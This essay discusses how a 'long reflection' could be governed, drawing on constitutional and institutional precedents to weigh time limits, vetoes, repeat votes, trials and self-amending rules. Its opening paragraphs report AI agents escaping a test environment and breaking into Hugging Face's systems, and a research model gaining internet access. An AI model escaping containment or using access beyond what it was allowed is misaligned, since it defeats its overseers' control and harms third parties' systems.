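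The AI companies' training pauses of 2026 offer a little evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller-scale training was under way but the largest planned runs were still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. Anthropic paused higher-risk training for several weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, said that most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for manual review.

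OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after a pause that The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* put at 11 days. In late November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to stop training more advanced models. Anthropic had delayed one stage of training, but neither company had announced a general halt.

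So the companies did hold back the riskiest work for longer, but none of these pauses had become long by then. This doesn't tell us much about MacAskill's proposal, since the companies were repairing their security and weren't trying to decide what humanity should aim for. The way the pauses ended is more relevant, because each company judged for itself when it had done enough to restart. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

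### Nepal's first Constituent Assembly

Nepal tried a time limit on a national scale. In April 2008, after a ten-year civil war, voters elected a Constituent Assembly of 601 members to write a new constitution and serve as the country's parliament. The interim constitution of 2007 gave the assembly two years from its first meeting, on 28 May 2008, and allowed up to six more months if a state of emergency prevented it from finishing.

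There was no emergency, but the two years ran out without a constitution. The parties disagreed above all about how to divide the country into federal provinces and whether ethnic identity should determine the boundaries. The members amended the interim constitution to give themselves another year. They then added three months, another three, and finally six, which doubled the original term to four years.

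An amendment needed the support of two thirds of the members, as did the new constitution if they couldn't agree on it unanimously. The parties found two thirds for more time four times, but never for a complete text. Almost everyone in the assembly could accept an extension, because it let them keep their seats and left every dispute open, while any map of the provinces would have created losers. The parties did use the extra time to make real progress on what to do with the former Maoist fighters.

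In November 2011 Nepal's Supreme Court ruled that the assembly could have one last extension of at most six months. If the assembly still hadn't produced a constitution by then, the country would have to turn to a new election, a referendum or some other constitutional route. In May 2012 the government proposed another three months and the court blocked it. The assembly's term ended on 27 May without a constitution, and the prime minister, Baburam Bhattarai, called an election for November.

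The interim constitution stayed in force, but Nepal no longer had a parliament. The November election didn't take place. In March 2013 the main parties put a caretaker government under the chief justice, Khil Raj Regmi, who had led the Supreme Court when it set the limit. Voters chose a second assembly in November 2013. The Maoists, the largest party in the first assembly, came third. The second assembly adopted a constitution in September 2015. Parties from the southern plains boycotted the vote, and protesters died in clashes with the police.

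The default shifted a lot of power, whether or not Regmi planned any of this. The lapse of the assembly removed the legislature, left the executive in place for a time, and eventually put a judge in charge. It also gave the Maoists' rivals an early chance to replace them.

A long reflection could fairly safely copy Nepal in electing new delegates to break a deadlock. Nepal's new delegates broke one that had outlasted four extensions, though the earthquakes of April and May 2015 also pushed the parties towards a deal. The rest of the case carries over less well. Nepal already had a court that politicians obeyed and an electorate that could choose a new assembly, while a worldwide reflection would have to create both in its charter. Nepal's assembly also had a definite product to deliver, and everyone could see that it hadn't delivered it.

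### A small group's veto

The opposite danger is a reflection that nobody can end. A charter's drafters might require near-unanimity to meet Ord's standard of a consensus that would last a thousand years. If the example assembly needed 90 votes to end the reflection, 11 delegates could keep it going forever, because the other 89 would be one vote short.

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that a long reflection could become permanent. He observes that small choices by many people add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government much stronger than the one needed to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People who grew up under that government would get used to a static world of moral discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required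 a strong consensus, a small group of them could keep it going indefinitely.

A calculation illustrates how the two parts of his argument combine. Suppose the charter chooses its 100 delegates at random from a huge population in which 10% of people want the reflection never to end and everyone else wants to end it now. The chance of drawing at least 11 opponents of ending, enough to block a 90-vote majority, is about 42%. If the 10% rises to 20%, the chance is about 99%. So the 90-vote rule becomes nearly impossible to satisfy well before most people have grown attached to the regime.

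One reply to Hanson is that even a permanent reflection would be better than extinction, or than a future in which competition gradually removes everything people now value. Hanson doesn't accept the second comparison. His book *The Age of Em* describes a world run by emulated human brains, and he would prefer an unregulated version of that world to an eternal reflection. This part of the dispute comes from different values, and no voting rule would resolve it.

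A second reply is that the ban could be much narrower than Hanson assumes. It could forbid only changes that are impossible to reverse even in principle, and allow many that are just hard to reverse. That would need far less policing and would leave a livelier world. But a ban that ignores cost may forbid very little, because with enough money and coordination people could perhaps undo almost every change short of extinction. A charter could still name clear cases of irreversible change short of extinction, such as launching a fleet of probes that nobody can catch. The narrower ban answers much of Hanson's worry about a static world, though whoever interprets it would have to decide the hard cases.

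Some defenders add that humans lived in fairly static societies for most of their history, so a reflection might not be as unnatural as Hanson suggests. This is some evidence that people could tolerate a reflection, but it also makes it more likely that they would never bother to end it.

Hanson's point about the veto applies only where the reflection continues by default and ending it takes a very large majority. Under a sunset clause, a small group could not prolong the reflection. The clause does less to address his point about habit, because a contented population could renew the mandate every ten years by a huge majority. Nepal's assembly extended its term four times, and it had sat for only two years before the first extension.

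### The conclave and its fallback

An obvious remedy for a veto is to lower the threshold after a long deadlock. The Catholic Church tried this for electing popes. Since 1179 an election by ballot has generally required two thirds of the cardinals' votes. John Paul II's 1996 constitution, *Universi Dominici Gregis*, kept that requirement for the first 33 or so ballots, over about twelve days. If nobody had been elected by then, an absolute majority of the cardinals could decide to let an absolute majority elect the pope, either from all the candidates or in a run-off between the leading two.

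The fallback weakens the two-thirds rule from the first ballot and can change the result even if it is never used. If 51 of 100 electors firmly support one candidate, a plain two-thirds rule means they need 16 more votes, and 34 opponents can hold out until the majority offers someone more widely acceptable. With the fallback, the 51 can keep voting for their candidate and wait twelve days. Their opponents can foresee this, and they have good reason to give way at once, because holding out would only bring them twelve uncomfortable days and the next pope's displeasure.

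The only conclave held under the 1996 rule, in 2005, is consistent with this account. The journalist Lucio Brunelli published what he said was an anonymous cardinal's diary, though nobody has confirmed its figures. According to the diary, Joseph Ratzinger had 65 of the 115 votes on the second ballot, already more than half. On the third he had 72, and Jorge Bergoglio had 40, just enough to deny him the 77 he needed. On the fourth, Bergoglio's support fell to 26 and Ratzinger won with 84. The fallback may have persuaded some of Bergoglio's supporters that resistance was pointless, but cardinals have often moved towards a clear leader under the ordinary rule too.

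In 2007 Ratzinger, by then Benedict XVI, removed the fallback. If the first 33 or so ballots fail, the cardinals now choose between the two leading candidates, neither of whom may vote, and the winner still needs two thirds. This protects a large minority, but the vote can deadlock if each candidate keeps more than a third of the votes.

The Church can risk a deadlocked conclave because a conclave is unpleasant for everyone in it. After an election that took almost three years, Gregory X ruled in 1274 that the cardinals should stay locked in and receive less food over time. Cardinals today are fed properly, but they are still shut off from the world, and the Church has no pope until they finish. In a long reflection, delegates who want to continue would lose nothing from a deadlock, because the reflection would go on.

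The timescale is also different. Suppose the example assembly required 67 votes to end the reflection, but only 51 after 30 failed annual votes. Thirty years is almost nothing compared with the future that MacAskill and Ord have in mind, so a patient majority would have little reason to compromise. But 51 delegates would find it much harder to stay united for 30 years than for twelve days, because many would retire or die and others would change their minds. If the majority survived that turnover, its judgement might be better evidence than 67 votes on a single afternoon. The charter's drafters could reasonably choose this fallback, provided they understood that it accepts a lasting majority in place of a broad one.

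### Ending it by mistake

A lower threshold makes it easier to end the reflection wrongly, and small risks add up when the delegates vote every year. If each vote has a 1% chance of ending the reflection when it should have continued, the chance of a wrong ending within 100 votes is about 63%.

The charter could require a second vote to confirm the first. If the second vote has a 1% chance of error, independent of the first, the yearly risk falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Over 100 years, the risk is about 1%. But if the second vote repeats the first one's error half the time, the yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, and the risk over the century is 39%.

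| Rule | Wrong ending within 100 years |
|---|---|
| One vote a year | 63% |
| One vote a year, with an independent second vote | 1% |
| One vote a year, with a second vote that repeats half the errors | 39% |
| One vote every ten years | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much of the benefit depends on the votes being independent. If the same delegates voted again a week later, with the same briefings and AI advisers, they would probably repeat most of their errors. New delegates, a delay of several years and different advisers would help more.

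Voting less often also helps, as the last row of the table shows, because it gives the assembly fewer chances to make a mistake. But a reflection that really was finished might then have to wait up to ten years for its next vote. Even with a good confirmation rule, such as an independent second vote every year, the risk of a wrong ending reaches 63% again after 10,000 years.

Renewal votes carry the same risk, since any of them could end the mandate by accident. If a monthly renewal wrongly fails 1% of the time, the chance that the reflection ends too early within ten years is about 70%. This is a reason to make later terms longer, as in MacAskill's sequence of a month and then a year, although longer terms also give Watts more reason to fear gradual lock-in. A grace period would work like the second vote, because the mandate would lapse only if two renewals in a row failed.

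Requiring a second vote also makes it harder to end the reflection when it should end. Suppose that once the work is finished, each vote has an independent 50% chance of passing. A single yearly vote would then end the reflection after two years on average, while requiring two votes to pass in the same year would take four. The extra two years are a small delay compared with the benefit of cutting the century's risk from 63% to 1%.

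That calculation covers only errors that vary from one vote to the next. Under a 90-vote rule, eleven delegates who have decided never to stop will block an ending every time. A charter could deal with both problems by requiring a smaller majority in two separate votes, such as 60 votes each time, held ten years apart with different delegates. Blocking an ending would then take 41 votes, and one mistaken vote would not be enough to end the reflection.

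## When should the conclusions bind, and can they bind in stages?

In the example assembly, 67 delegates can vote to end the reflection. The ban on irreversible acts applies only while the assembly sits, so that vote also frees everyone to act. The charter has no clause for adopting a conclusion, so the 67 don't have to agree on anything else. Each could have a different vision of the future and send out ships to pursue it once the reflection ends.

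A more careful charter would separate three events. Deliberation on a question *closes* when the assembly stops hearing arguments about it. The assembly *adopts* a conclusion when it gives one answer official force. Someone then *carries out* the conclusion, and that may be impossible to undo.

Ordinary law often separates adopting a decision from carrying it out. On 11 November 2026 Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, approved a constitutional amendment that permits laws revoking the citizenship of some dual nationals, but the vote itself didn't revoke anyone's citizenship. According to UA.News' *Swedish parliament approves constitutional change on dual nationals’ citizenship*, the amendment doesn't create a procedure for revoking citizenship, and the next government will decide which crimes could lead to it.

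Each event can have its own rule. Suppose the example assembly is considering whether to settle other star systems with digital minds instead of humans. Its charter might set these invented thresholds:

| Event | Votes needed | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the question | 51 | 51 votes reopen it |
| Adopting an answer | 67, then 67 again five years later | 51 votes repeal it |
| Launching the ships | 80, after a trial | Nobody can |

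The thresholds rise as mistakes become harder to correct. Closing a question too early does little harm if the delegates can reopen it the following year, so a bare majority is enough. A launch needs 80 votes, which lets 21 delegates block it indefinitely. That is a serious drawback, but those delegates can't stop the others from adopting the answer and acting on it in reversible ways.

### Closing questions one at a time

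Some questions will be ready for a decision before others. Carlsmith's possible ideal selves might agree on what to rule out long before they agree on what to build, and an assembly could settle the easy questions first.

Separate votes also reveal more about what people believe. The Swedish citizenship amendment was part of a package that also made abortion a constitutional right and allowed new limits on freedom of association. Albeu's *Sweden enshrines the right to abortion in its constitution* reports that the Left Party and the Greens supported the abortion clause but voted against the package because of the rest. The vote was 292 to 51, with six members not taking part. Someone who saw only that result would overestimate the opposition to abortion rights.

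A package can also pass even if a majority opposes each part of it. Suppose 40 of the 100 delegates strongly want conclusion A and mildly oppose conclusion B, another 35 strongly want B and mildly oppose A, and the other 25 oppose both. In separate votes, A gets 40 votes and B gets 35. If the first two groups agree to support both conclusions as a package, it gets 75 votes, more than the 67 needed to pass.

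Although that kind of bargain is a poor way to find out whether A is true, it may be a good way to settle a conflict of interests. Moorhouse and MacAskill's division of the universe, in which the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians get everything else, works only if both parts are voted on together. If the assembly settled the Milky Way question first, the majority would have what it wanted and could then vote against giving the utilitarians their share. So a charter might require separate votes on questions about what is right but allow a single vote on a compromise.

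### Minimum and maximum times

A charter can also control how quickly a proposal moves from one event to the next. In *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment* (2016), the constitutional lawyer Richard Albert calls a minimum period for considering an amendment a deliberation floor and a maximum a deliberation ceiling. Italy sets a floor by requiring each house of parliament to debate an amendment twice, at least three months apart. Australia has both, since voters must decide on an amendment between two and six months after parliament passes it. Some constitutions also include what Albert calls safe harbours, periods when nobody may propose an amendment. In Estonia, for example, a rejected amendment can't be proposed again for a year.

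Canada's general amendment procedure normally gives the provinces at least one year to consider a proposal and never more than three. Some clauses of the Meech Lake Accord of 1987, which would have recognised Quebec as a "distinct society", fell under this procedure, while others needed unanimous consent but had no deadline. The government treated them as one package that needed unanimous consent within three years. Eight of the ten provinces, with almost 95% of the population, approved the accord, but it failed because the other two provincial legislatures had not approved it by the deadline.

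Albert suggests that the deadline may have encouraged the brinkmanship that helped to defeat the proposal. As time runs out, each missing vote becomes more valuable, so people who haven't yet voted can demand concessions or wait. The Equal Rights Amendment to the US constitution followed a similar course. Congress proposed it in 1972 and thirty states ratified it within a year, but only five more did so, even though Congress extended the seven-year deadline by over three years.

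Most amendments to the US constitution before the twentieth century had no ratification deadline. Congress proposed the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, on congressional pay, in 1789, but it took until 1992 for enough states to ratify it. Albert worries that in such cases, support collected over generations can look like a supermajority even though no single generation had one.

A model with invented numbers illustrates how this could happen. Suppose a charter asks 100 regions to ratify a conclusion and needs 67 to do so. Each year, each region has a 5% chance of briefly supporting the conclusion and ratifying it, and a region that has ratified can't withdraw. After 22 years about 68 regions will have ratified (1 − 0.95²² ≈ 0.68), even though only about five supported the conclusion in any one year. Albert proposes letting ratifiers withdraw or making them confirm old decisions after a long gap,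 either of which would fix the problem in this example.

This matters more for a long reflection than for a national constitution, because over thousands of years almost any idea will be popular somewhere. A long floor also looks more attractive than in national politics, where governments have urgent problems to solve. But constitutional history offers little evidence about floors that long. Albert considers a floor of 20 years, then points out that national constitutions last 19 years on average, so people might replace the whole document before the vote took place.

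### A second vote by different people

In Sweden, parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice in identical words, with a general election rather than a fixed interval between the votes, according to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*. The stated purpose is to allow time for reflection and make sure people have thought through the consequences.

The interval between the two votes can be short. Legit.ng's *Sweden Approves New Citizenship Rules Affecting People With Dual Nationality* (2026) gives 20 May as the date of the first vote on the citizenship package, less than six months before the second. Voters could change the membership of parliament in September, but an election is a weak check on a proposal that nearly every party supports, and only the Left Party and the Greens opposed this one.

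As another check in such cases, Legislationline's *The Instrument of Government of Sweden* lets a third of the members force a referendum on a pending amendment, held on the same day as the election. Voters can reject the amendment but not rewrite it.

The Riksdag has also decided to make future amendments harder. According to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026), at least half of all members will have to support an amendment at the first vote and two thirds at the second. Putting the higher threshold second suits a staged process, because a modest majority can put an idea forward for serious examination but only a broad one can make it binding.

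Sweden's two votes are a sensible model for how a long reflection could adopt conclusions, especially if the second set of delegates comes from different places or holds different views. They are less useful as a model for carrying the conclusions out, because the Riksdag can wait until after the second vote to check most of an amendment's consequences, and repeal it if it turns out badly.

### The Last Judge

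Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) considers a final check, by someone outside the process, on a decision that nobody could repeal. Before irrevocably starting an AI built to act on humanity's predicted wishes, its programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

One of Yudkowsky's two main reasons for allowing the judge so little power is that the judge would belong to the past. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, he thinks, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He expects that something about a good future would horrify people today, because morality will have improved. A judge who could edit the outcome might remove the improvements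 along with the errors.

His other reason is fairness. The programmers have no special moral authority, and anyone who could adjust the outcome until they liked it would in effect have taken over the world. As he puts it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He thinks a refusal would leave humanity no worse off than before.

Repeated refusals can amount to steering, though, because the judge could hold out for a favourite if the programmers kept offering new outcomes. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts, noting that a choice among three options gives them about 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3), whereas a choice among sixteen would give four. A charter that borrowed the idea would therefore need to limit how often the judge could refuse.

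A veto helps only if the judge doesn't refuse too many right conclusions. In an invented example, a right conclusion is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0. If the assembly has an 80% chance of being right, acting without a judge has an expected value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Adding a judge who refuses three quarters of the wrong conclusions and a tenth of the right ones raises this to 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67. If the judge is easier to shock and refuses a quarter of the right ones instead, the value falls to 0.55. The veto lowers the expected value once the judge refuses more than about 19% of the right conclusions.

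Yudkowsky wasn't sure his proposal would need a judge, and left the question to future theory. A long reflection would have more trouble finding one, because after several centuries of worldwide debate there might be nobody left outside it. People who had ignored the debate could serve as a jury, but they might also be the most easily horrified by its results. Rejecting those results would also be risky if a catastrophe could strike while the delegates tried again.

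### When a trial is worth the cost

The delegates could also test a conclusion by adopting it provisionally, in ways that people could reverse, and watching what happened. For example, they might let digital minds govern a few towns for 50 years before letting them govern other star systems.

In another invented example, suppose the conclusion has an 80% chance of being right, and that a right conclusion is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing. Acting on it at once has an expected value of 0.80. A trial uses up 2% of the value but exposes three quarters of errors, which the delegates then correct. This raises their chance of reaching the right conclusion to 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.95, so the expected value with a trial is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93.

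More generally, let p be the chance that the conclusion is right, d the share of errors that a trial exposes, and c its cost as a share of the total value. A trial is worth running when

(1 − c)(p + d(1 − p)) > p.

If everything else in the example stays the same, the trial is no longer worthwhile when the loss from running it reaches about 15.8%, when the conclusion already has a 97.4% chance of being right, or when the trial exposes fewer than about 8.2% of errors.

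The delegates could also repeat the trial. If each new trial exposes three quarters of the remaining errors, two trials are better than one, but the drawbacks of a third trial outweigh its benefits.

| Trials | Chance of being right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 98.75% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.94 |

In practice, the errors that one trial misses will often be ones that no similar trial can detect. For example, a 50-year trial might reveal that a town's institutions are unstable, but it couldn't reveal a fault that takes 500 years to appear. In such cases, a second trial would have no benefit and would lower the value to 0.91.

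The calculation also assumes that the delegates still have a better option when they discover an error. If the trial has used up the alternatives, discovering the error gains nothing and the trial is worth 0.98 × 0.80, or 0.78, which is less than acting at once. So the delegates have to preserve the alternatives until the trial ends.

Dai's worry about overconfidence applies here too. Delegates who believed they were 98% likely to be right would skip the trial, since the cut-off is 97.4%. If their true chance of being right was 80%, they would lose about 0.13 by skipping it.

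### Commitments that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues for making commitments explicitly temporary. He expects advanced AI to make it possible to enforce commitments indefinitely, so a law passed in ignorance might become permanent. He therefore wants major new laws and institutions to include reauthorisation clauses, so that they lapse after, say, 20 years unless people approve them again. He thinks the case is especially compelling for questions people aren't yet wise enough to decide well, such as the rights of AIs and the use of resources in space.

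This applies the sunset clause to the conclusions instead of to the assembly's own mandate. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead by then, and he thought the dead had no right to bind the living. Madison replied that the living could fairly owe something for the improvements earlier generations leave them. He also thought that property depending on the old laws would lose value as the expiry date approached. Both objections apply to a long reflection, where settlers would be reluctant to build on land they might lose in a few years.

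If digital minds think 1,000 times faster than humans, a law that expires after 20 calendar years would feel to them as if it lasted 20,000. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead. That would match their experience better, but whoever owned the most computers could make a law expire sooner by running them harder.

### Intelsat

MacAskill's main example of a temporary commitment that worked is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) recounts that the United States was ahead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and wanted a worldwide system quickly, largely to gain prestige over the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to work with other countries on the network. In August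 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat, with Comsat as its manager.

Voting shares depended on expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. The agreements limited the total share of countries that joined later, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

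In return for these terms, the Americans promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would put the Europeans in a stronger position. The talks opened in February 1969, and the negotiators agreed on a text in May 1971, after three conferences. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, after two thirds of the members had signed. They capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat over a transition lasting until 1979, and included a procedure for countries that wanted separate regional systems.

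The promise to renegotiate was therefore genuine, and the United States lost its majority as a result. But much had already been settled during the interim period. The American telephone company AT&T had been planning a network of medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations. The network would mainly have served rich countries. Under Intelsat, the US government successfully pushed for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and need only simpler ground stations. They covered every continent by 1969, the year the talks began. The interim agreements also required the later ones to keep the principle of a single global system and protect the members' investments.

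MacAskill and Hadshar explain that the United States was willing to give up later influence in exchange for speed and control over the early choices, because it expected those choices to matter most. Its negotiators also tried to prolong the interim period as much as possible. The interim terms stayed in force until the definitive agreements replaced them in 1973, so the Americans had little to lose from slow talks.

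Intelsat is good evidence that temporary terms can get reluctant parties to join and that a powerful country will sometimes honour a promise to reopen them. It is weaker evidence that such terms keep options open. Satellites wear out, so later members could in principle have replaced the network with a different one. If a temporary charter permitted ships to leave for other stars, later members would have no similar chance to reverse that decision. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that a country whose lead is growing may be less willing to trade away its later influence, and AI could give a country such a lead.

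### Whether anything should bind for good

A reader of Forethought's essay *Viatopia* suggests aiming for a viatopia "all the way down", a society that never gives a final answer to how to live. The reader worries that people might otherwise leave a good intermediate state for a future that seems excellent to them but is narrow and pitiable. The same limits that led them to choose it would keep them from seeing the difference.

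This is a good argument for keeping *conclusions* provisional. No test can show that the assembly has found the right answer, and treating a moral principle as provisional does little harm, because people can act on it wholeheartedly and still listen to objections.

*Acts* are much harder to keep provisional. Suppose a charter gives one country a 20-year licence to use the resources of the solar system, and the country's industry there doubles in size every year. When the licence expires, that industry will be about a million times its original size (2²⁰), and nobody else may be strong enough to take the resources back, in which case the temporary licence will have settled who has power. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that almost all usable resources lie outside the solar system, so decisions about who owns them are decisions about almost everything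 that will ever happen.

MacAskill includes rights for digital minds among the best candidates for temporary rules, but they raise a different difficulty. If a law lets people create a billion such minds and then expires, the minds will still exist. Taking away their rights could be a terrible wrong, and shutting them down could be worse. The assembly could limit how many minds people create during the trial, but the same problem would arise for any that were created.

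People can't escape the problem by never acting, either. The expansion of the universe slowly carries galaxies out of reach, so a society that waited forever would permanently lose them without having decided to. Ord estimates that the loss would stay small for up to millions of years, which leaves plenty of time to reflect.

MacAskill suggests temporary restrictions on expansion into space. New laws or treaties could forbid travelling beyond the solar system, or claiming anything there, without international agreement, perhaps with an exception for verified scientific missions. Some restrictions could take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. Someone would still have to enforce the rules, perhaps with the help of AI. But people could lift a mistaken restriction and would have lost only the time they spent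 waiting, whereas they couldn't undo a mistaken grant of the galaxy.

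## Can the process lawfully rewrite the rule that lets it change rules?

Temporary rules are useful only if people can lawfully replace them, and sooner or later they will want to replace the amendment rule too. The example assembly seems to allow this, since clause 3 lets 67 delegates change "any clause". Suppose 67 delegates vote to lower the threshold to 60, and ten years later 62 vote to delete the ban on irreversible acts. The other 38 reply that the ban still stands, because a rule can't authorise its own replacement, so the threshold was always 67.

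The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published an argument in 1969 that would support them. His example was Article 88 of Denmark's constitution. Under that article, parliament passes an amendment, voters elect a new parliament, and the new parliament passes the same text. The amendment then goes to a referendum, where it needs a majority that includes at least 40% of eligible voters. Ross asked whether the Danes could use this procedure to change Article 88 itself.

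### Ross's argument

Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, gives the core of the argument in three lines. With Ross's conclusion added, it runs as follows:

1. The Danes can change their constitution by the procedure in Article 88, and only by that procedure.
2. They follow that procedure and adopt a new article, which provides for a different procedure and no other.
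3. The new article is therefore valid, and the Danes can change their constitution only by the different procedure.
4. Step 3 contradicts step 1, although step 1 is one of the premises that led to it.
5. No valid argument with consistent premises has a conclusion that contradicts one of them, so the new article can't get its validity from the old one.

*A Fossilised Constitution?* (da Silva, 2004) explains that Ross saw law as a hierarchy in which each rule gets its validity from a higher one. A minister's regulation is valid because a statute authorises it, and the statute is valid because the constitution does. Nothing stands above the amendment clause, so if it can't authorise its own replacement, a new clause could take over only as a social fact, as a revolutionary government does. Ross thought Danes plainly didn't see it that way, since voters, politicians and courts would all treat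 a new Article 88 as illegal unless it was adopted through the procedure in the existing one. Futility Closet (2016) quotes him as saying of the two possible answers that "both seem unacceptable".

Denmark had already changed its amendment rule. Before 1953, constitutional changes needed the support of 45% of the electorate. A proposal failed in 1939 with about 44.5%, although about 92% of those who voted supported it. The 1953 constitution passed with about 45.8%, and its Article 88 lowered the requirement to 40%.

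Ross also compared the problem to a father telling his son to stop obeying him. If the son acts independently because his father told him to, he is still obeying, and another order could end his independence.

Ross also objected that a rule which refers to itself is meaningless. In "this very statement is false", for example, trying to spell out which statement is meant leads back to the same words forever. Hart answered that a clause such as "nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" has a definite content because it also refers to other things. Ross eventually narrowed his objection to sentences that refer only to themselves. Few amendment clauses do that, so the contradiction is the more serious problem.

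### Adding dates to the rule

Hart had replied to an earlier version of the puzzle in 1964 by arguing that the old and new clauses govern successive periods. "Changes need 67 votes in 2100" doesn't contradict "changes need 60 votes in 2101". *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) develops a similar idea, arguing that self-reference in legal change represents the passage of time, which basic logic cannot express.

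Peter Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), objects that it isn't enough for the old and new clauses to be in force at different times. The new clause still gets its authority from an inference in which the old one is a premise, and that inference fails if the two are inconsistent as propositions, no matter when each was in force.

This objection works if the dates are not part of the rule. Suppose clause 3 instead reads, "Until the assembly replaces this clause under its own terms, changes need 67 votes." The delegates can then vote to replace it and conclude that changes now need 60 votes, without contradicting the clause.

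Ratti has a more practical objection. Hart's answer assumes that the new clause replaces the old one, but it might stand beside it, in which case both would be in force in 2101 and would conflict. Ratti thinks the answer works only if the legal system has a principle that later rules override earlier ones, or if the new clause expressly repeals the old. National legal systems usually have such a principle. A long reflection's charter would start without centuries of legal custom behind it, so its drafters should include a sentence stating the principle.

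### A rule above the constitution

Ross's own solution was to deny that Article 88 is the highest rule. He placed an unwritten rule above it, which requires people to obey the authority that Article 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor until it names another, and so on. When the Danes change Article 88, the new article gets its validity from this higher rule, which never changes, so there is no contradiction. He compared it to parents telling their children to obey a babysitter until she names someone to take over.

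Da Silva mainly objects that Ross gives no reason to believe in this rule except that it solves his problem. One could just as easily imagine a highest rule that lets every citizen resist a successor, or one that requires the richest person in the country to approve the successor. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, calls the solution "comical and unscientific".

The philosopher Norbert Hoerster raised an objection that matters more for a long reflection. He imagined settlers on a desert island who adopt Ross's rule, followed by about a hundred generations that each replace the amendment clause. The 101st generation might have no reliable record of what the founders agreed. Even with a perfect record, he thought, they would care only whether their contemporaries accept the current clause. A reflection of 10,000 years would last some 400 generations. Under Ross's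 rule, a single forged or mistaken amendment early on would invalidate everything that followed from it.

The United States had a break of this kind early in its history. Its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required every state to agree to any change. The present constitution instead provided that it would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it, which happened in June 1788. Suber's *Paradox of Self-Amendment* cites the legal scholar Thomas Reed Powell, who argued that the new constitution wasn't properly established until ratification became unanimous in May 1790. George Washington had been president for a year by then, and hardly anyone now concludes that he acted unlawfully during that year.

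### Validity by acceptance

Suber thinks Ross's mistake is to treat legal change as deduction. If every valid law had to follow from an earlier valid law, the chain would have to go back forever. No real chain does, so no law would be valid. At some point a rule must get its authority from something other than another rule. Drawing on Hart, Suber proposes that this authority comes from acceptance by the people who live under the law and from the practice of its officials. He compares this to a contract with a clause that forbids changes to the contract. The parties can still agree to drop the clause, because their agreement gave it force.

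On this view a new amendment clause can be valid even if Ross is right about the contradiction. People usually accept a change made under the old procedure and reject one that isn't, but logic doesn't require them to. Suber's evidence is that 47 American states have changed their own constitutional amendment clauses. He found no court that had struck down such a change and no opponent who had called one paradoxical, though opponents had every reason to use any argument.

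This is the best of the three accounts of how law works. It can even explain how an institution resumes after long disuse. Futility Closet describes the High Court of Chivalry, a medieval English court for disputes about coats of arms, which had not sat for centuries when it received a case in 1954. It first had to rule on whether it still existed, and it ruled that it did. No earlier rule could have settled the question beyond doubt, but people accepted the court's answer.

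Da Silva and Ratti would reply that appealing to acceptance concedes Ross's point. Da Silva argues that nobody can extend an authority that someone else granted them. Just as a president can't enlarge the presidency's powers by decree, even if the constitution has no clause against it, a parliament can't rewrite the terms on which it amends the constitution. If it does so and everyone goes along, on this view, a new legal order has replaced the old one. Suber can agree with that description and ask what difference it makes. It made very little in Denmark in 1953. It could make more in a long reflection, because a country that had promised to obey "this charter" might claim that the promise lapsed when the charter's amendment rule changed.

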